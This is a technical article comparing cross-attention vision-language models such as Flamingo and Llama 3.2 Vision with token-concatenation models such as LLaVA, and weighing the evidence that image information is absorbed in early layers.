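# Cross-attention vision-language models and the claim that image information is absorbed in early layers

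## How images enter a language model

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes in images and text and produces text, such as a photo caption or an answer to a question about a document or chart. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on the field, divides such a model into an image encoder, which turns pixels into a list of vectors, a language model, which produces the words, and a mechanism that joins the two. Most open models, including LLaVA and Qwen-VL, put the image vectors into the language model's input sequence alongside the words. These are called token-concatenation models. Cross-attention models, such as DeepMind's Flamingo (2022) and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision (2024), keep the image vectors out of the sequence. Their language layers process only text positions, and a few added layers give those positions access to the image.

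Researchers who trace image information through these networks often report the early-layer claim, that the text representations absorb the information needed from the image in the early or middle layers, after which the model can do without the image. The evidence comes mostly from token-concatenation models, and it is unclear whether the claim carries over to a model with no image tokens to drop, or even what it would mean there. Answering that requires some detail about what each design computes.

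### The transformer decoder

Both designs build on the transformer decoder, the standard architecture for language models. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), one per position. The network assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole text.

To generate text, the software picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again.

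Every position has a vector called the residual stream. The vector starts as the token's embedding, which is learned and is the same wherever the token occurs, and each layer adds its output to this vector. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

A layer has two parts. Self-attention moves information between positions. From the residual stream $h_i$ at each position it computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, each by multiplying $h_i$ with a learned matrix. Position $i$ then takes a weighted average of the values at other positions, where the weights depend on how well its query matches their keys:

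$$a_{ij}=\operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right),\qquad \text{update}_i=W_O\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,v_j .$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and $W_O$ is another learned matrix. The weights for a given $i$ sum to one. The restriction $j\le i$ is the causal mask, which lets a position draw only on itself and earlier positions. Each layer runs many of these computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. The feed-forward part, a small network, then processes each position separately. It can transform the information already at a position but cannot bring in information from other positions, so image information can reach a text position only through attention.

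Because of the causal mask, a new token at the end of the sequence cannot change the vectors at earlier positions, so these need not be recomputed. Software caches the keys and values of every past position in each layer, and for each new token computes one new query, key and value per head. In a token-concatenation model, this cache includes the keys and values of the image.

### Image tokens in the sequence: LLaVA

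LLaVA's image encoder cuts the picture into square patches and produces a vector for each. A small adapter, called the projection, maps these vectors to the width of the language model's residual stream. The prompt contains a placeholder for the image, which the software replaces with the projected vectors, one per position. *When Looking Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of hallucination in several such models, relies on this layout to identify which attention weights concern the image. Its code computes the span of image tokens from the placeholder's location and the length of the expanded sequence.

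After that, the language model treats an image token like any other position. It has a residual stream, it produces queries, keys and values, and every layer adds to it. Two different things therefore go on in each layer. A text position can take in image information through attention, which is a read. The layer also changes the vectors at the image positions themselves, which is an image update. By layer 20, a text position that attends to an image token receives a value computed from a vector that 19 language-model layers have already reworked. Image tokens exchange information with one another along the way, and if some text precedes the image they can take in that text as well. (If the question comes after the image, the causal mask keeps it out of the image tokens altogether.)

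Image tokens change as they pass through the language model's layers. An experiment that removes them after layer 20 therefore removes vectors that differ from the encoder's output. It also stops later layers from reading the image tokens or updating them. Removing the tokens saves a good deal of computation, since each one would otherwise be processed in every remaining layer, and much of the interest in the early-layer claim comes from this saving.

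### Flamingo's gated block

Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022), in *Flamingo*, started from language models that DeepMind had already trained on text, versions of its Chinchilla model with 1.4, 7 and 70 billion parameters. They froze these models, meaning that training on images never changed their weights, and inserted new layers between the old ones. The result models the text $y$ given the images $x$ that precede each token:

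$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}p(y_\ell\mid y_{<\ell},\,x_{\le \ell}).$$

An image first passes through a frozen encoder, a convolutional network that Alayrac and colleagues had pretrained to match images with their captions. The encoder outputs a grid of vectors, which is flattened into a list. The list's length varies with the input (a video gives a longer list than a photograph), so a module called the Perceiver Resampler reduces it to a fixed size. The Resampler has 64 learned vectors that act as queries. Over six layers, they attend to the encoder's output and to themselves, since the keys and values include both. The resulting 64 vectors, called the image features, summarise the image and are the only form in which the language model receives it.

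The inserted block then applies two gated steps. Here $y_\ell$ is the residual stream at text position $\ell$, and $X=(x_1,\dots,x_{64})$ are the image features. The first step is cross-attention, which differs from self-attention only in that the queries come from the text and the keys and values come from the image.

$$\mathrm{CrossAttn}(y_\ell,X)=W_O\sum_{j=1}^{64}a_{\ell j}\,W_V x_j,\qquad a_{\ell j}=\operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Q y_\ell)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

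The block scales this result by a gate and adds it to the residual stream. A feed-forward layer follows, with a gate of its own:

$$y'_\ell=y_\ell+\tanh(\alpha_{\text{attn}})\,\mathrm{CrossAttn}(y_\ell,X)$$

$$y''_\ell=y'_\ell+\tanh(\alpha_{\text{ff}})\,\mathrm{FF}(y'_\ell)$$

The frozen language layer then takes $y''_\ell$ as its input and runs its ordinary self-attention and feed-forward steps.

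Each $\alpha$ is a single learned number per layer that starts at zero. Since $\tanh(0)=0$, an untrained block adds nothing, and at the start of training the network gives exactly the same output as the original language model. Training then adjusts how far each gate opens, and in the smallest Flamingo all of them moved away from zero. When Alayrac and colleagues removed the gating from that model, its overall score, an average over five benchmarks relative to the best published results, fell from 70.7 to 66.5, and training became unstable. Training the language model's weights instead of keeping them frozen caused a larger drop, from 70.7 to 62.7, which they attributed to the model gradually losing what it had learned from text.

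Two features of these formulas matter for experiments that intervene on the block. First, the feed-forward step acts on the whole vector $y'_\ell$, so it adds to the residual stream even where cross-attention contributes nothing. Deleting a block is therefore a different experiment from blocking its access to the image. Second, the softmax runs over image features only. In LLaVA, it covers both image and text tokens, so a head can put its weight on text instead of the image. In Flamingo, a cross-attention head's weights sum to one over the image features even when the image is of no use at that point, so the gate and the size of the value vectors determine how much gets through.

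In a cross-attention model, the language layers use the image features $X$ but never update them. Each block has its own matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$, so the keys and values differ from block to block, but all of them are computed from the same 64 vectors in $X$.

Flamingo also accepts sequences in which many images alternate with text, so it needs a rule for which images each text position can attend to. Alayrac and colleagues define a function $\phi(\ell)$ that gives the index of the last image before text position $\ell$, or zero if there is none. A mask blocks cross-attention to all other images. They found this more effective than direct access to all earlier images, and it let the model handle 32 images at test time after training on at most five per sequence. Because a caption on a web page may appear above or below its image, text positions on a random half of the web pages attended to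 the next image instead of the previous one during training.

Earlier images still affect later text indirectly under this mask. A text position that has attended to the first image carries some of the image's content in its residual stream. Later text positions can get that content through the frozen self-attention layers, even though the mask prevents them from attending to the first image itself. The same route exists with a single image. A word late in the answer may get its image information directly from the image features or through an earlier word, and an experiment that blocks only one of these paths leaves the other open.

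How often the block appears depends on model size. Flamingo-3B has one before each of its 24 language layers. Flamingo-9B has one before every fourth of its 40 layers (10 in total), and Flamingo-80B has one before every seventh of its 80 layers (12 in total), both starting with the first layer. The wider spacing saves memory and computation but modestly reduces quality. In all three models, a text position has access to the image before the first language layer runs.

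### Llama 3.2 Vision

Meta released Llama 3.2 Vision in September 2024, in versions with 11 billion and 90 billion parameters. The model card, *Llama 3.2 11B Vision*, describes the model as the text-only Llama 3.1 plus a separately trained adapter, whose cross-attention layers feed the image encoder's output into the language model. The overall design is the same as Flamingo's, though many details differ.

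The largest difference between Llama 3.2 Vision and Flamingo is how many image features the text can attend to. *Llama 3.2 Vision*, Graphcore Research's walk-through of the 11B model, explains that the software resizes the picture and fits it into up to four square tiles, each 560 pixels wide. It divides each tile into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives 40 × 40 = 1,600 patches, and the encoder adds one summary vector per tile. One tile thus yields 1,601 image features, and four tiles yield 6,404. PyTorch's *Source code for torchtune.models.llama3_2_vision._model_builders*, part of a fine-tuning library, is consistent with this count, since it caps the image input at 128,080 vectors, exactly enough for twenty four-tile images. Llama 3.2 Vision has no Resampler to reduce the number of features, so a text position has between 25 and 100 times as many to attend to as one in Flamingo, and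 most of them still belong to a particular patch.

Each image feature also combines information from several layers of the encoder. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report on the model family, the encoder has 40 transformer blocks, of which the last eight are gated layers that Meta inserted before it trained the cross-attention layers. For every patch, the adapter takes the encoder's intermediate vectors at indices 3, 7, 15, 23 and 30 and joins them end to end with the final one. The six vectors, each of length 1,280, form one of length 7,680, which the adapter projects to 4,096, the width of the language model. Early encoder layers represent something closer to edges and textures, and late ones something closer to objects, so the language model presumably receives both. This seems sensible in a cross-attention model, because later layers cannot add image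 detail that is missing from the encoder's features.

The cross-attention layer itself follows Flamingo closely. In the implementation in vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, the update at a text position with residual stream $h$ comes to

$$h'=h+m\,\tanh(g_{\text{attn}})\,\mathrm{CrossAttn}(N(h),X)$$

$$h''=h'+m\,\tanh(g_{\text{ff}})\,\mathrm{FF}(N(h'))$$

where $N$ rescales a vector to a standard size, $g_{\text{attn}}$ and $g_{\text{ff}}$ are the two gates, and $m$ is either 0 or 1 (more on it below). PyTorch's *Source code for torchtune.models.llama3_2_vision._component_builders* adds the particulars of the attention step. It has 32 query heads, which share eight sets of keys and values. It normalises queries and keys before comparing them, and it applies no position encoding, so a feature's place in the picture has to be part of the feature already. The encoder takes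 care of that by adding a position vector to each patch at the start.

Published descriptions of where these layers sit do not quite agree. A copy of the 11B model's configuration file on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, lists 40 layers, numbered 0 to 39, with cross-attention at indices 3, 8, 13, 18, 23, 28, 33 and 38, which are five apart. Another Hugging Face configuration, for a model derived from Meta's instruction-tuned 11B version, lists the same indices. But *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* puts the cross-attention layers "after every fourth self-attention layer".

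Most of the discrepancy comes from counting. The 40 layers in the configuration are the 32 layers of the original text model plus the eight added cross-attention layers. Each cross-attention layer forms a group of five with four text layers, so the indices are five apart. The remaining offset of one comes from the order within each group. PyTorch's code attaches a cross-attention layer to every fourth text layer, and PyTorch's *Source code for torchtune.modules.model_fusion._fusion_layers* shows that the attached layer runs first by default. Cross-attention therefore comes before the 4th, 8th, 12th and so on up to the 32nd text layer, and the $n$-th cross-attention layer has index $5n-2$, which matches the configuration files. If it came after those text layers instead, the indices would be 4, 9, 14 and so on up to 39. The model runs three text layers without any access to the image before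 the first cross-attention layer, four text layers between each cross-attention layer and the next, and one text layer after the last.

The offset is small, but it affects how to interpret the layer numbers in published results. "Layer 13" in a paper on Llama 3.2 Vision normally refers to the configuration's numbering, which covers all 40 layers. It is the third cross-attention layer, and eleven text-only layers come before it. In the numbering of the underlying text model, this cross-attention layer falls between layers 11 and 12, counting from 1.

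The 90B model has the same spacing. In a Hugging Face configuration for a model derived from it, 20 of the 100 layers are cross-attention layers, placed at every fifth index from 3 to 98.

| Model | Text layers | Cross-attention layers | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flamingo-3B | 24 | 24 | before every text layer |
| Flamingo-9B | 40 | 10 | before text layers 1, 5, 9 … 37 |
| Flamingo-80B | 80 | 12 | before text layers 1, 8, 15 … 78 |
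| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 32 | 8 | before text layers 4, 8, 12 … 32 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 80 | 20 | before text layers 4, 8, 12 … 80 |

Prompts for Llama 3.2 Vision contain one placeholder token per image, which marks where the image belongs in the text. It can be confused with the placeholder in LLaVA, which is replaced by a long span of image tokens. In Llama 3.2 Vision the placeholder remains a single token, and its embedding is a learned vector that is the same for every image, so at the input it holds no information about what the image shows. Any image content in its residual stream in later layers has come through the cross-attention layers or from another text position, as it would for an ordinary word.

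Based on that marker, the cross-attention mask determines which image features each text position can attend to. A position that precedes every image can attend to none, but its softmax weights must still sum to one. For such a position, vLLM's code sets the factor $m$ in the formulas to 0, which cancels both the attention update and the feed-forward update, so the residual stream leaves the layer unchanged. Meta's sample prompt puts the placeholder at the very front, before the marker that begins the text, so that the whole text follows the image.

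Generation uses two caches. The self-attention cache grows with every new token, as in any language model. The cross-attention cache holds the image's keys and values, which the model computes once for each cross-attention layer and reuses for the whole answer. Dropping image features partway up the network would save less computation than it does in LLaVA, because the language model's feed-forward layers never process those features.

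### Where the design stands now

Meta has since stopped using cross-attention in its Llama models. Llama 4, released in April 2025, puts image and text tokens into one sequence from the first layer on, which Meta calls early fusion, so it belongs with the token-concatenation models. A few open models still use cross-attention, including MoshiVis (2025), from the French laboratory Kyutai, which gives a speech model access to images through gated cross-attention layers. Llama 3.2 Vision is still the natural choice for research on how cross-attention models work internally. Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) used it as their cross-attention model in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, alongside two models that add image tokens to the prompt.

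### Tools for looking inside

One of several methods for studying image information in these networks is the attention map, which shows the weights $a_{ij}$ of a layer, for one head or averaged over several, often drawn on top of the picture. In Graphcore Research's map of the cross-attention layer at index 33, the weight around the word "laptop" was on the laptop in the photograph. Graphcore Research cautioned that the model has 256 cross-attention heads and that such maps are only a rough indication.

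Attention knockout sets chosen attention links to zero in chosen layers and measures how much the answer's probability changes. Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of the model, for example on a different image, into another run and checks whether the second run's answer changes to match the first. Both methods intervene in the computation, so unlike an attention map, they can show that a link or state affects the output.

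The logit lens applies the model's output matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer to show which tokens would score highest if the network ended there. A linear probe is a linear model trained to predict some property, such as the coordinates of a point in a chart, from the model's internal vectors. Tartaglini and colleagues point out that a probe can succeed using information that the model itself ignores.

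## The early-layer claim in models that take images as tokens

The early-layer claim developed in 2024, when several groups looked for a layer after which models like LLaVA could run without some or all of their image tokens. LLaVA-1.5 uses 576 image tokens per picture, far more than the number of words in a typical question. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024) made the claim most directly in *Boosting Multimodal Large Language Models with Visual Tokens Withdrawal for Rapid Inference*, arguing that image information moves into the text tokens "within the first few layers", so the deep layers don't need the image tokens.

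Four different claims fit this description:

- Text positions read the image mainly in the early layers.
- The model can run without any image tokens after some layer.
- Most image tokens are redundant, so a small share of them is enough.
- The feed-forward parts of the early layers store the information that the model needs to answer questions about an image.

Any of these can be true while another is false. If half of a photograph is sky, hundreds of tokens may be redundant even in a model that uses the rest in its last layer. A 32-layer model that takes in all its image information in layers 10 to 15 can drop the image after layer 15, even though it took in none in the early layers.

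### How many image tokens the model needs

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2*, measured how each generated token distributed its attention in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a 32-layer model, on 1,000 prompts from captioning, question-answering and reasoning datasets. Image tokens made up 64% of the input, but after layer 2, 85% of the attention went to the system prompt, the fixed text that opens every conversation. The average system-prompt token then received 472 times as much attention as the average image token, compared with about twice as much in the first two layers. Chen and colleagues suggested that a few text tokens, which they called anchors, collect the image information in the shallow layers, and that later layers attend to these anchors instead of the image.

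Their pruning method, FastV, follows from this idea. At a chosen layer, it ranks the image tokens by the average attention they receive from other tokens and removes the lowest-ranked ones from all later layers. The model needs no retraining. The table gives some scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Nocaps and Flickr30k measure how closely the model's captions match human-written ones, and A-OKVQA and MMMU measure accuracy on questions.

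| Image tokens removed | Nocaps | Flickr30k | A-OKVQA | MMMU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 99.8 | 67.9 | 76.7 | 34.8 | 69.8 |
| 50% after layer 2 | 99.7 | 67.5 | 77.0 | 34.4 | 69.7 |
| 75% after layer 2 | 94.6 | 63.6 | 75.5 | 34.8 | 67.1 |
| 90% after layer 2 | 72.1 | 43.7 | 70.1 | 35.0 | 55.2 |
| 90% after layer 5 | 88.6 | 59.3 | 70.6 | 33.9 | 63.1 |
| 50% at random, before layer 1 | 100.9 | 65.5 | 75.3 | 34.3 | 69.0 |

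FastV is best known for showing that removing half the image tokens after layer 2 cuts computation by about 45% with almost no drop in benchmark scores, but this is weak evidence about layer 2. In the last row, removing half the tokens at random before the language model has processed any of them lowers the average score by less than one point. In a separate comparison, random removal after layer 2 came within two points of attention-based removal on all four benchmarks. If it hardly matters which half is removed or when, the simplest explanation is that neighbouring patches carry much the same information.

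The rows with 90% removal are more informative about timing. The average falls by 14.6 points when the cut comes after layer 2 and by 6.7 points when it comes after layer 5, so the model was still using information from those tokens after both layers. Captioning scores fall the most. The score on MMMU, a set of college-level exam questions, barely changes under any setting, which suggests that LLaVA-1.5-7B answers most of them without much help from the image. Including such a benchmark in the average makes any pruning method look safer than it is.

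Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What’s in the Image?*, found even greater redundancy in a larger model, InternVL2-76B. They first gave it the prompt "describe the image" and kept only the internal states of that prompt and of the 5% of image tokens that received the most attention in each layer. From these states alone, the model then answered new yes-or-no questions about the picture. Its average accuracy was 81.5%, compared with 84.8% when it processed the whole image afresh for each question. With the states of the prompt alone, accuracy was 61.0%, not far above the 50% that guessing would give. The text had therefore taken in some of the image but not most of the detail these questions asked about. (The surviving 5% may also hold content from the discarded tokens, since image tokens attend to one another in every layer.)

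### Removing all image tokens partway up

FastV leaves some image tokens in place up to the last layer, so it cannot show that the model stops needing the image. Lin and colleagues removed all of them. Their method, Visual Tokens Withdrawal, runs the model normally up to a chosen layer and continues with the text positions alone. This is a form of cut-off test, an experiment that blocks every read after a chosen layer and measures how much performance remains. If $S(k)$ is the score with the image available only in the first $k$ of $L$ layers, and $S(0)$ is the score without an image, then the share of the image's benefit that survives is

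$$R(k)=\frac{S(k)-S(0)}{S(L)-S(0)} .$$

The main test used MME, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions on 14 subjects, including counting, colours, text recognition and landmarks. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 1866.10 with the image in all layers and 970.89 without it. With the image in layers 1 to 16 only, Lin and colleagues measured 1872.43, which gives $R(16)\approx1.01$. The model therefore did not need the image tokens in its last 16 layers on this benchmark. When they put a blank white picture in layers 1 to 16 instead, the score was 845.39, lower than with no picture at all. They took this as a sign that misleading information had moved into the text tokens by layer 16.

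Subtracting $S(0)$ matters because the model gets more than half of its MME score from the questions alone. The same correction would help with other benchmarks, but few pruning results include the model's score without the image.

The result at layer 16 is solid, but sixteen layers are half the network, not the "first few layers." Lin and colleagues removed the image tokens at similar or greater depths in other models, at layer 20 of 40 in LLaVA-1.5-13B and layer 18 of 28 in Qwen2-VL-2B. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, they set layer 16 by hand so that their method would need less computation than FastV. They also propose a procedure for choosing the layer. It uses 20 examples to compare the model's output probabilities with and without image tokens after each candidate layer, and accepts the first layer at which the two nearly agree. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, this procedure selected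 layers between 12 and 15 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, depending on how strict the criterion was.

One of their control experiments suggests that the model still reads the image tokens well above the first few layers. They removed the tokens at a random layer between 8 and 24. The score fell from 85.83 to 76.05 on POPE, which asks whether an object is in the picture, and from 64.09 to 55.61 on MMBench, a broad multiple-choice test. Removing the tokens at layer 16 lowers neither score, so the losses presumably come from the removals before that layer. If so, layers 8 to 15 still take in image information that these tasks require. Scores on ScienceQA and MMMU hardly changed, as expected if those benchmarks depend little on the image.

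Short answers are another limitation. A model can answer "yes" or "no" at the end of its pass over the prompt. A long description takes hundreds more passes, and each new token can attend to the image directly. *VisiPruner* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested this by deleting the image's keys and values from the cache after LLaVA-1.5-7B had processed the prompt. On GQA, a benchmark with answers of one or two words, deleting them in all layers lowered the score only from 62.0 to 61.7. On MM-Vet, which asks for open-ended answers, the score fell from 31.2 to 26.1. Deleting them only in layers 9 to 15 lowered the MM-Vet score to 28.3. The score rose to 33.8 when they were deleted only in layers 1 to 8, and was 31.1 when they were deleted only in layers 26 to 32.

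InternVL2-76B behaves similarly. When Kaduri and colleagues stopped generated tokens from attending to the image in any layer, the model could still name the main objects, because the prompt tokens had already absorbed a rough summary of the image, but it missed smaller objects and added ones that weren't there. Its performance recovered almost fully when they blocked attention only after layer 40 of 80. The model therefore attends to the image throughout generation, in the same range of layers for each new word, so "early" in the early-layer claim can only refer to depth in the network, not to the start of generation.

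### Which layers do the reading

A cut-off test shows by which layer the model has finished reading the image, but not where in the earlier layers this happens. To find out, in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) used attention knockout on LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers. They took six types of question from GQA, about 920 of each, and kept only those that the model answered correctly. For each layer, they blocked chosen attention links in a window of nine layers around it and measured the relative change in the probability of the model's original answer.

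Blocking the links from the question to the image lowered the probability of the answer most at layers 0 to 4, by about 60% on average. Blocking them near layer 10 lowered it by about 21% for four of the six question types and by less for the other two. Blocking the links from the last position, where the answer appears, directly to the image made almost no difference. The last position got its information from the question tokens, mostly in the middle layers. Logit lens results were consistent with this. The correct answer became readable at the last position around the middle of the network, at first with a lower-case initial, and later layers only capitalized it.

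They also separated the image tokens that showed the objects in the question from the rest. The drop at layers 0 to 4 came mainly from the other tokens, and the drop near layer 10 came mainly from the tokens that showed the relevant objects. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues concluded that integration has two stages, in which the question tokens first receive general information about the whole image and, some layers later, information about the particular objects they refer to.

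Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *LLaVA-Mini*, reached a similar view by removing all image tokens from four layers of LLaVA-1.5 at a time, first layers 1 to 4, then 5 to 8, and so on. On GQA and MMBench, the model could no longer use the picture when the tokens were removed from early layers, but removing them from late layers hardly mattered. Based on this finding, they built LLaVA-Mini with four extra transformer layers in front of the language model, where the words of the prompt can attend to all 576 image tokens. A compression module then reduces the image to a single token, and the language model receives only this token and the words, which now carry information from the image.

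| Model | Image tokens entering the language model | GQA | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 576 | 62.0 | 64.3 |
| LLaVA-Mini, no extra layers | 1 | 54.2 | 57.7 |
| LLaVA-Mini, no extra layers | 144 | 58.9 | 64.9 |
| LLaVA-Mini, one extra layer | 1 | 55.5 | 60.4 |
| LLaVA-Mini, four extra layers | 1 | 60.9 | 65.6 |

LLaVA-Mini takes in image information through four layers placed before the language model, then passes the language model a single image token. It performs nearly as well as LLaVA-1.5 with 77% less computation, which shows that a model can learn to absorb nearly all the image information it needs before the language model starts. The result doesn't show whether LLaVA-1.5 absorbs image information similarly early, because Zhang, Fang and colleagues trained LLaVA-Mini's language model together with the new layers, and it may well have adapted to them.

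#### The case against early fusion

Fan and colleagues dispute the evidence from the first few layers, and their argument turns on a side effect of blocking attention. The weights at each text position must sum to one. If a text position $i$ gives a total weight $m_i=\sum_{v\in V}a_{iv}$ to the set $V$ of image tokens, then blocking those tokens changes its weight on every remaining token $j$ to

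$$a'_{ij}=\frac{a_{ij}}{1-m_i}.$$

If half of the attention was on the image, blocking that attention doubles all the other weights. The model may then fail because it receives a distorted mixture of text, even if it had been getting nothing useful from the image. Researchers call a token an attention sink when it absorbs attention weight without contributing much content.

To separate the two explanations, Fan and colleagues kept the total attention weight on the image but moved all of it to one randomly chosen image token. This leaves the rest of the distribution unchanged but cuts the text position off from the other 575 image tokens. LLaVA-1.5-7B scores 61.95 on GQA. Blocking text-to-image attention in layers 1 and 2 lowered the score to 57.41, but moving the weight to one token gave 61.98. For layers 1 to 7, the scores were 57.18 with attention blocked and 61.51 with the weight on one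 token. So the model scores almost as well when text positions can attend to only one image token in layers 1 to 7, as long as the total weight on the image stays the same.

Further tests showed that only layer 1 needed an image token as a sink, while in layers 2 to 7 the system prompt could serve instead. The same image tokens received the most attention in the shallow layers whatever the question was, and masking the top tenth of them in layers 1 and 2 changed nothing. A logit lens on these layers mostly produced words about the kind of task, such as "number" at layer 10 for a question beginning "How many cars". Fan and colleagues concluded that the shallow layers identify what the question asks for and make little use of the image.

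From about layer 9 the results reversed. Moving the attention weight to a single token no longer helped, and the GQA score fell to 49.42, slightly below the 51.73 with simple blocking. In these layers, the image tokens that receive the most attention are the ones the answer depends on. Masking the most-attended tenth of the image tokens in layers 9 to 15 lowered the GQA score to 54.09, while masking the least-attended tenth left it at 61.93.

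This is a strong objection to the usual reading of the 60% drop in LLaVA-1.5-13B. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues blocked attention without replacing the sink, so some or all of that drop could be the side effect. Their finding that irrelevant patches caused most of the drop fits this explanation, since a sink need not show anything relevant. The objection applies much less to the drop near layer 10. But Fan and colleagues ran the single-token test on the 7B model, and the 13B model may take in more image information in its early layers, since Zhang, Yadav and colleagues found that the question takes in more from irrelevant patches in that model.

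The sink explanation does not fully account for the removal experiment in *LLaVA-Mini* either. Removing the image tokens from layers 1 to 4 stops the text tokens from reading them, but it also stops those layers from updating the image vectors, so layer 5 receives them unprocessed. Fan and colleagues found that these updates hardly depend on image tokens attending to one another. When they redirected both kinds of attention in layers 1 to 7, the GQA score was still 60.78. They suggest that the shallow layers instead convert each image vector into a form the language model can use. If that is correct, the early layers are necessary for processing the image tokens, even though the text tokens read little from the image tokens in those layers.

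The experiment by Kaduri and colleagues supports the same conclusion in a different model. They asked InternVL2-76B to describe 80 photographs and allowed text positions to attend to the image only in layers 20 to 40 of its 80 layers. Another language model then compared the objects in each description with those in the original description. The agreement score was between 0.75 and 0.81 out of 1, and even an unaltered description scores only about 0.8 because the judging is inconsistent. The test shows that text positions don't need to read the image in the early layers, but it doesn't show that those layers are dispensable, because layers 1 to 19 still updated the image tokens. Attention maps of individual objects are consistent with this result. In layers 30 to 39, the map peaked on or next to the right object 73% of the time, compared with 10% in the first ten layers.

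### Facts in early feed-forward layers

The claim about storage has a different origin. *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Basu, Grayson and colleagues, 2024) studies where a model retrieves facts it learned in training, such as the city in which a building stands, when the question identifies the building only through a picture. "Storage" here means the model's learned weights. The model identifies the building from the picture and retrieves the fact about it from its feed-forward parts.

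They used a form of activation patching called causal tracing. Suppose the picture shows the Space Needle and the question is "Which city is this building located in?" The model answers "Seattle". They then run the model again with the same picture but replace "this building" with "Taj Mahal", so that the question no longer refers to the picture and the probability of "Seattle" drops. Finally, they copy the internal states of one layer, or a few neighbouring layers, from the original run into the altered one. A layer counts as causal if this restores the probability of "Seattle".

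In LLaVA-7B, the feed-forward parts of layers 1 to 4 had this effect. In the text-only model that LLaVA builds on, Basu and colleagues used the same method and found the effect in layers 4 to 7, and only when they copied five layers at once. The middle layers were also involved when a question added a condition in words, such as asking for a director's film from a particular year. As a check, they altered the weights of a single early feed-forward layer to correct about 450 wrong answers, and the average probability of the right answer rose from 0.07 to 0.82. Editing early layers worked better than editing middle or late ones.

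This method changes the words but not the picture, so it locates where the phrase "this building" starts to affect the answer. That is related to, but different from, the point where image information reaches the text. To study this transfer, Basu and colleagues used attention contributions, which combine attention weights with the vectors that attention passes on. The contributions from the image to the phrase were highest in the first self-attention layer and came mainly from the last 36 or so of the 576 image tokens. Basu and colleagues suggest that these tokens summarise the picture. However, they are also the image tokens closest to the question, they come from the bottom edge of every picture, and they stood out in all three datasets. No intervention tested whether the answer depends on these tokens, and Fan and colleagues' results for layer 1 give some reason to doubt that it does.

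Basu and colleagues studied LLaVA and a multimodal version of Microsoft's Phi-2. They left out models with cross-attention layers because token-concatenation models had recently done better on popular benchmarks.

### Why the layer numbers differ

The models have between 28 and 80 layers, so part of the disagreement disappears once the layer numbers become shares of the total depth.

| Study | Model | Layers | Layers that matter | Share of depth |
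|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basu and colleagues | LLaVA-7B | 32 | 1–4 (feed-forward) | first eighth |
| Zhang, Yadav and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 40 | 0–4, and near 10 | first eighth, and about 25% |
| Lin and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 | none after 16 | first half |
| Fan and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 | 9–15 | about 28–47% |
| Kaduri and colleagues | InternVL2-76B | 80 | 20–40 | 25–50% |

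Kaduri and colleagues call layers 20 to 40 the middle layers, but these layers make up the second quarter of the network. Fan and colleagues' middle layers fall in the same quarter, as does the end of the range in which Lin and colleagues found that the image could be removed. The drop near layer 10 in LLaVA-1.5-13B is at the lower edge of this quarter, though a nine-layer window is too wide to locate it precisely. Much of the apparent conflict between "early" and "middle" is about what to call the second quarter, and the real disagreement is about the first.

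The choice of measure probably matters most in the shallow layers. Attention weights are high there in every model in these studies, so anyone who takes them as a measure of information will conclude that the model reads the image in those layers. Blocking attention appears to confirm this, but that test is subject to the sink problem. The results also depend on what researchers record. An answer can lose 60% of its probability and still be the most likely one, so a knockout study that records probabilities will show larger effects than one that counts correct answers.

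The result also depends on the task. GQA questions name an object and need a one-word answer, so the question tokens can gather all the necessary image information before the model answers. In a description, each new word has to draw on its own part of the image. Lin and colleagues expect harder tasks to need more layers before the image tokens can be removed, and questions with two conditions did involve a wider range of layers in Basu and colleagues' data. Differences between models are the hardest to assess because very few experiments have used the same method and task on several model families.

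Work from 2026 has not settled where these models absorb image information. Researchers have variously reported fusion in shallow layers with a return to the image in late layers, integration in intermediate layers, and a route that changes with the task. The earlier results depend so much on the measure and the question that a single answer for all token-concatenation models now seems unlikely.

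### What the claim amounts to in late 2026

For token-concatenation models, the best-supported claim is that image tokens can be removed partway through the layers. On short-answer benchmarks, several of these models lose little or no accuracy when all image tokens are removed about halfway through, or somewhat later for Qwen2-VL-2B. For longer answers, the model still needs the image tokens in the lower half of its layers for every word it generates. The redundancy of image tokens is also well established, though it is weaker for captions than for multiple-choice questions, and it doesn't show at which depth the model absorbs image information.

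The claim that text tokens take in image information mainly in the first few layers is doubtful. It rests mainly on attention weights and on blocking experiments that did not control for attention sinks. The experiment that did control for them, in LLaVA-1.5-7B, found that text tokens took in almost no useful image information before about layer 8. The evidence therefore fits "by the middle of the network" better than "in the early layers". The storage claim rests largely on one study of factual questions and concerns knowledge in the model's weights more than information from the image.

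Much of this evidence comes from the LLaVA-1.5 models of 2023. If text tokens take in image information in the second quarter of the network, they take it from image vectors that the first quarter of the language model has already updated.

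## Can the claim be stated for a cross-attention model?

The experiments behind the early-layer claim used models whose layers both read and update the image representations. The layers in Llama 3.2 Vision and Flamingo models don't update them, and in most of these models only some layers can read them. Only parts of the claim apply to such models. The judgments below about which parts apply, along with the tests and layer counts, are inferences from the two architectures, not published findings. The algebra connecting the architectures comes from published work.

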